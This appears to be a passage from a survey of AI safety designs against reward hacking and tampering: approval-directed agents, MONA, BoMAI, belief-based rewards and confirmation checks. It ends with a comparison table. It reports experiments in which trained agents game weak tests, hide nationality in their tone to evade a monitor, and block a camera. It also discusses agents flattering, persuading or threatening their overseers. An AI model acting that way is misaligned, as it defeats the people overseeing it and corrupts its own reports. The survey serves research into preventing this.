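The theory assumes that an action distorts the feedback on all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions mainly raise approval of themselves. For example, an assistant might give a speech that persuades its user that speeches are helpful. The experiment also used an unusually good judge, a network that had already learned the task from the true reward.

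### Approval now or approval later

Decoupled approval builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents*, which take whatever action a person would approve of most at that moment. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents them as an alternative to machines that pursue their own goals.

Approval-directed agents differ from agents that maximise total approval. Suppose an assistant gives honest advice for ten days and earns an approval of 0.8 each day, a total of 8. It could instead spend the first day making its user dependent on it, which earns 0.1, and then earn 1 on each of the other nine days, a total of 9.1. An agent that maximises total approval makes the user dependent. An approval-directed agent compares only the approval for the first day, 0.8 against 0.1, and gives honest advice. But it would flatter the user if flattery earned 0.9 that day.

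Act-based agents may tolerate some mistakes about what people want. Arbital's *Act based agents* points out that an AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. An AI with a slightly wrong long-term goal might need a much better understanding to see why it should not kill anyone who gets in its way. Subtler harms are harder to avoid, because the person has to recognise them. The AI also has to predict the person's actual approval, but it could learn to predict the press of a button instead.

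In 2026, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* reopened the discussion by separating Christiano's idea from his proposed way of building it, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). IDA gives a person AI assistants, trains a new AI to reproduce the assisted person's judgments, and repeats the process with the new AI as the assistant. The essay, written for people who doubt that IDA would work, explains that an approval-directed AI would not lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to, but adds that this is much harder to achieve than it sounds.

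In the comments on the essay's Alignment Forum version, one reader argued that people can't serve as proof that the problem is solvable if they are subject to the same *alignment tax*, the performance that developers give up for safety. This is a fair point about people as evidence, but the agents can still be useful. An employee who does only what an employer would endorse can get a lot done, though a competitor without that restriction may do more.

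### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, applies this idea to training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets undeserved reward through two or more steps that would not have been enough separately. An agent might disable a check in one step and exploit its absence in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action, $a_i$, to maximise

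$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j),$$

so reward from the second step also reinforces the first. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps. The overseer does not have to recognise the hack, because if disabling the check looks pointless, the agent gets no reward for doing so, and the later reward never reinforces it.

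Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards within each comparison.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less observed reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

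**Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but said an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". Its decisions became much less accurate when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect it.

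In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 25, the scores are 0.9 and 1.75. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but a range of planning horizons still gave good performance without cheating.

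The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result was used as approval for the rewriting step. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that signal. Better forecasters might cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market, for instance, might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it came from cheating.

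MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that returned the answers its tests expected. A model could also manipulate whoever gives the approval within a single step. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

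How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If the overseer has perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval comes from an expert's own policy, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. But it would be unlikely to discover anything like AlphaGo's Move 37. That move looked like a blunder to the best human players, so nobody would have approved it in advance. In January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

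*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested what happens when the approval is imperfect. It confirmed that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and the MONA agent with ideal approval in none. When a learned overseer replaced the ideal approval, the agent in the best run didn't cheat either, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, and more training might help. But because the agent rarely did its task, the results aren't good evidence that learned approval is both safe and useful.

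### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that plans many steps ahead but maximizes only the reward in its current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where an operator reads its messages, types replies and enters its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it can't increase its reward for that episode.

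This argument assumes that BoMAI understands where its reward comes from. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers have always been the same, like the number on Cohen's magic box and the number the camera sees. If BoMAI believes its reward is the number in memory, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that will later alter the memory.

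Cohen and colleagues therefore give each possible model of the world a prior weight proportional to

$$\beta^{\,\ell}, \qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where $\ell$ is the amount of memory the model uses during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. If this takes 20 extra units of memory and $\beta$ is 0.1, its weight falls by a factor of $10^{20}$. A model that updates the outside world only between episodes avoids the penalty.

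They prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, so does the chance that BoMAI never permanently stops using models that would give it a reason to interfere outside. The guarantee requires three main assumptions:

- The true world is among the models that BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to interfere outside uses more memory than a correct model.
- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody tampers with the computer.

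The guarantee sets no limit on how many episodes this will take. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that it gets no reward after the door opens, and to learn this well before it knows enough to make dangerous plans, but their argument is informal.

BoMAI also learns from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. These episodes become rarer over time. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better. But no real computer could run the algorithm, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

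The room does not stop BoMAI from influencing the operator. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can spot mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier answer. They do not consider deception dangerous here, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works. But an operator who carries out a convincing but faulty plan could do serious harm, even if BoMAI never had an incentive to affect anything outside the room. BoMAI might also threaten the operator, who could defuse the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

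### Combining two repairs

Other designs change how an agent evaluates its plans. Belief-based rewards remove the motive to fake observations, and an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no motive to alter that function. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues note that designers can combine the two. At step $k$, the agent then maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R\big(B^{k}_t;\,\Theta^R_k\big).$$

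$B^k_t$ is the belief state that the agent's present world model would produce at a later step, and $\Theta^R_k$ is the agent's present reward function. The agent cannot improve this score by replacing its world model or reward function in the future.

The combination needs the assumptions of both parts. One assumption is that the agent's beliefs contain the relevant facts. Designers can make this more likely by rewarding the agent only when it is nearly certain. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that there is an apricot on the plate. If its reward equals its confidence, checking the plate doesn't change its expected reward. If it gets 1 for being at least 99 percent sure and 0 otherwise, a conclusive check raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.9.

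An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can waste effort. If the designers are about to correct the function, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds. The designers must also still choose what the reward should refer to. If it refers to what a person wants, the agent may still change the person. Everitt and colleagues did not turn the combination into a practical algorithm or test it, leaving both to later work.

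### A check through a direct input

Probable environment hacking exploits an agent's dependence on its beliefs about the world, and belief-based rewards increase that dependence. On Arbital, Yudkowsky briefly suggests being wary of any "do what I mean" AI that could cause a catastrophe purely because of what it believes about its environment. Its designers could require a check that uses something the AI senses directly.

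Yudkowsky doesn't work this out, but a simple version would allow a drastic action only if the AI judges it to be right *and* a confirmation signal has just arrived. A distant simulator might convince the AI that its programmers want paperclips, but it can't press the real confirmation button. The default has to be inaction, because if the AI went ahead unless someone pressed a stop button, people would have to notice the mistake in time.

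A check like this can bring back the original problem with observation-anchored values. An AI that is sure its programmers want paperclips, but needs a signal before it can make them, has a reason to forge the signal or pressure someone into sending it. The designers would also have to remove this motive, for example by never rewarding an action during training for making later confirmation more likely.

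They also have to define "drastic" without relying on the AI's beliefs. An AI that thinks a company's servers are simulated may not consider deleting them drastic. A fixed rule, such as requiring confirmation for every deletion or large payment, avoids this problem but slows down a lot of harmless work, and it only works if the person confirming an action understands it.

### How the designs compare

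None of the designs prevents all five of the failures in the table. The entries assume that each design's own conditions hold.

| Design | Input tampering | Reward-function tampering | Learning the wrong cause | Influencing people | False beliefs about the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback about other states | Exposes false rewards if enough reports are sound | Exposes false rewards if enough reports are sound | Helps only if the reports describe the right thing | No protection if the influence affects most reports | No protection; the agent must know its own state |
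| Quantilising | Less likely if good options outnumber corrupt ones | Less likely if good options outnumber corrupt ones | No protection | Less likely if few good options involve it | No protection |
| Decoupled approval | No motive if it distorts all feedback equally | No motive if it distorts all feedback equally | No protection | No motive if it raises all approval equally | No protection |
| Approval-directed agents and MONA | No motive to prepare it over several steps | No motive to prepare it over several steps | Overseers can reject mistakes they recognise | No motive to win later approval; one-step flattery remains | Overseers can reject mistakes they recognise |
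| BoMAI | No lasting motive to arrange it outside the room | No lasting motive to arrange it outside the room | Eventually rules out some harmful models of its reward | Can still persuade the operator | No guarantee until it has learned enough |
| Belief-based reward, ignoring future changes | No motive if the reward reads beliefs correctly | No motive | No protection | Depends on what the reward refers to | More exposed, because reward depends on beliefs |
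| Direct input check | May add a motive to forge the signal | No protection | Can stop drastic mistakes | May add a motive to pressure whoever confirms | Can stop drastic mistakes |
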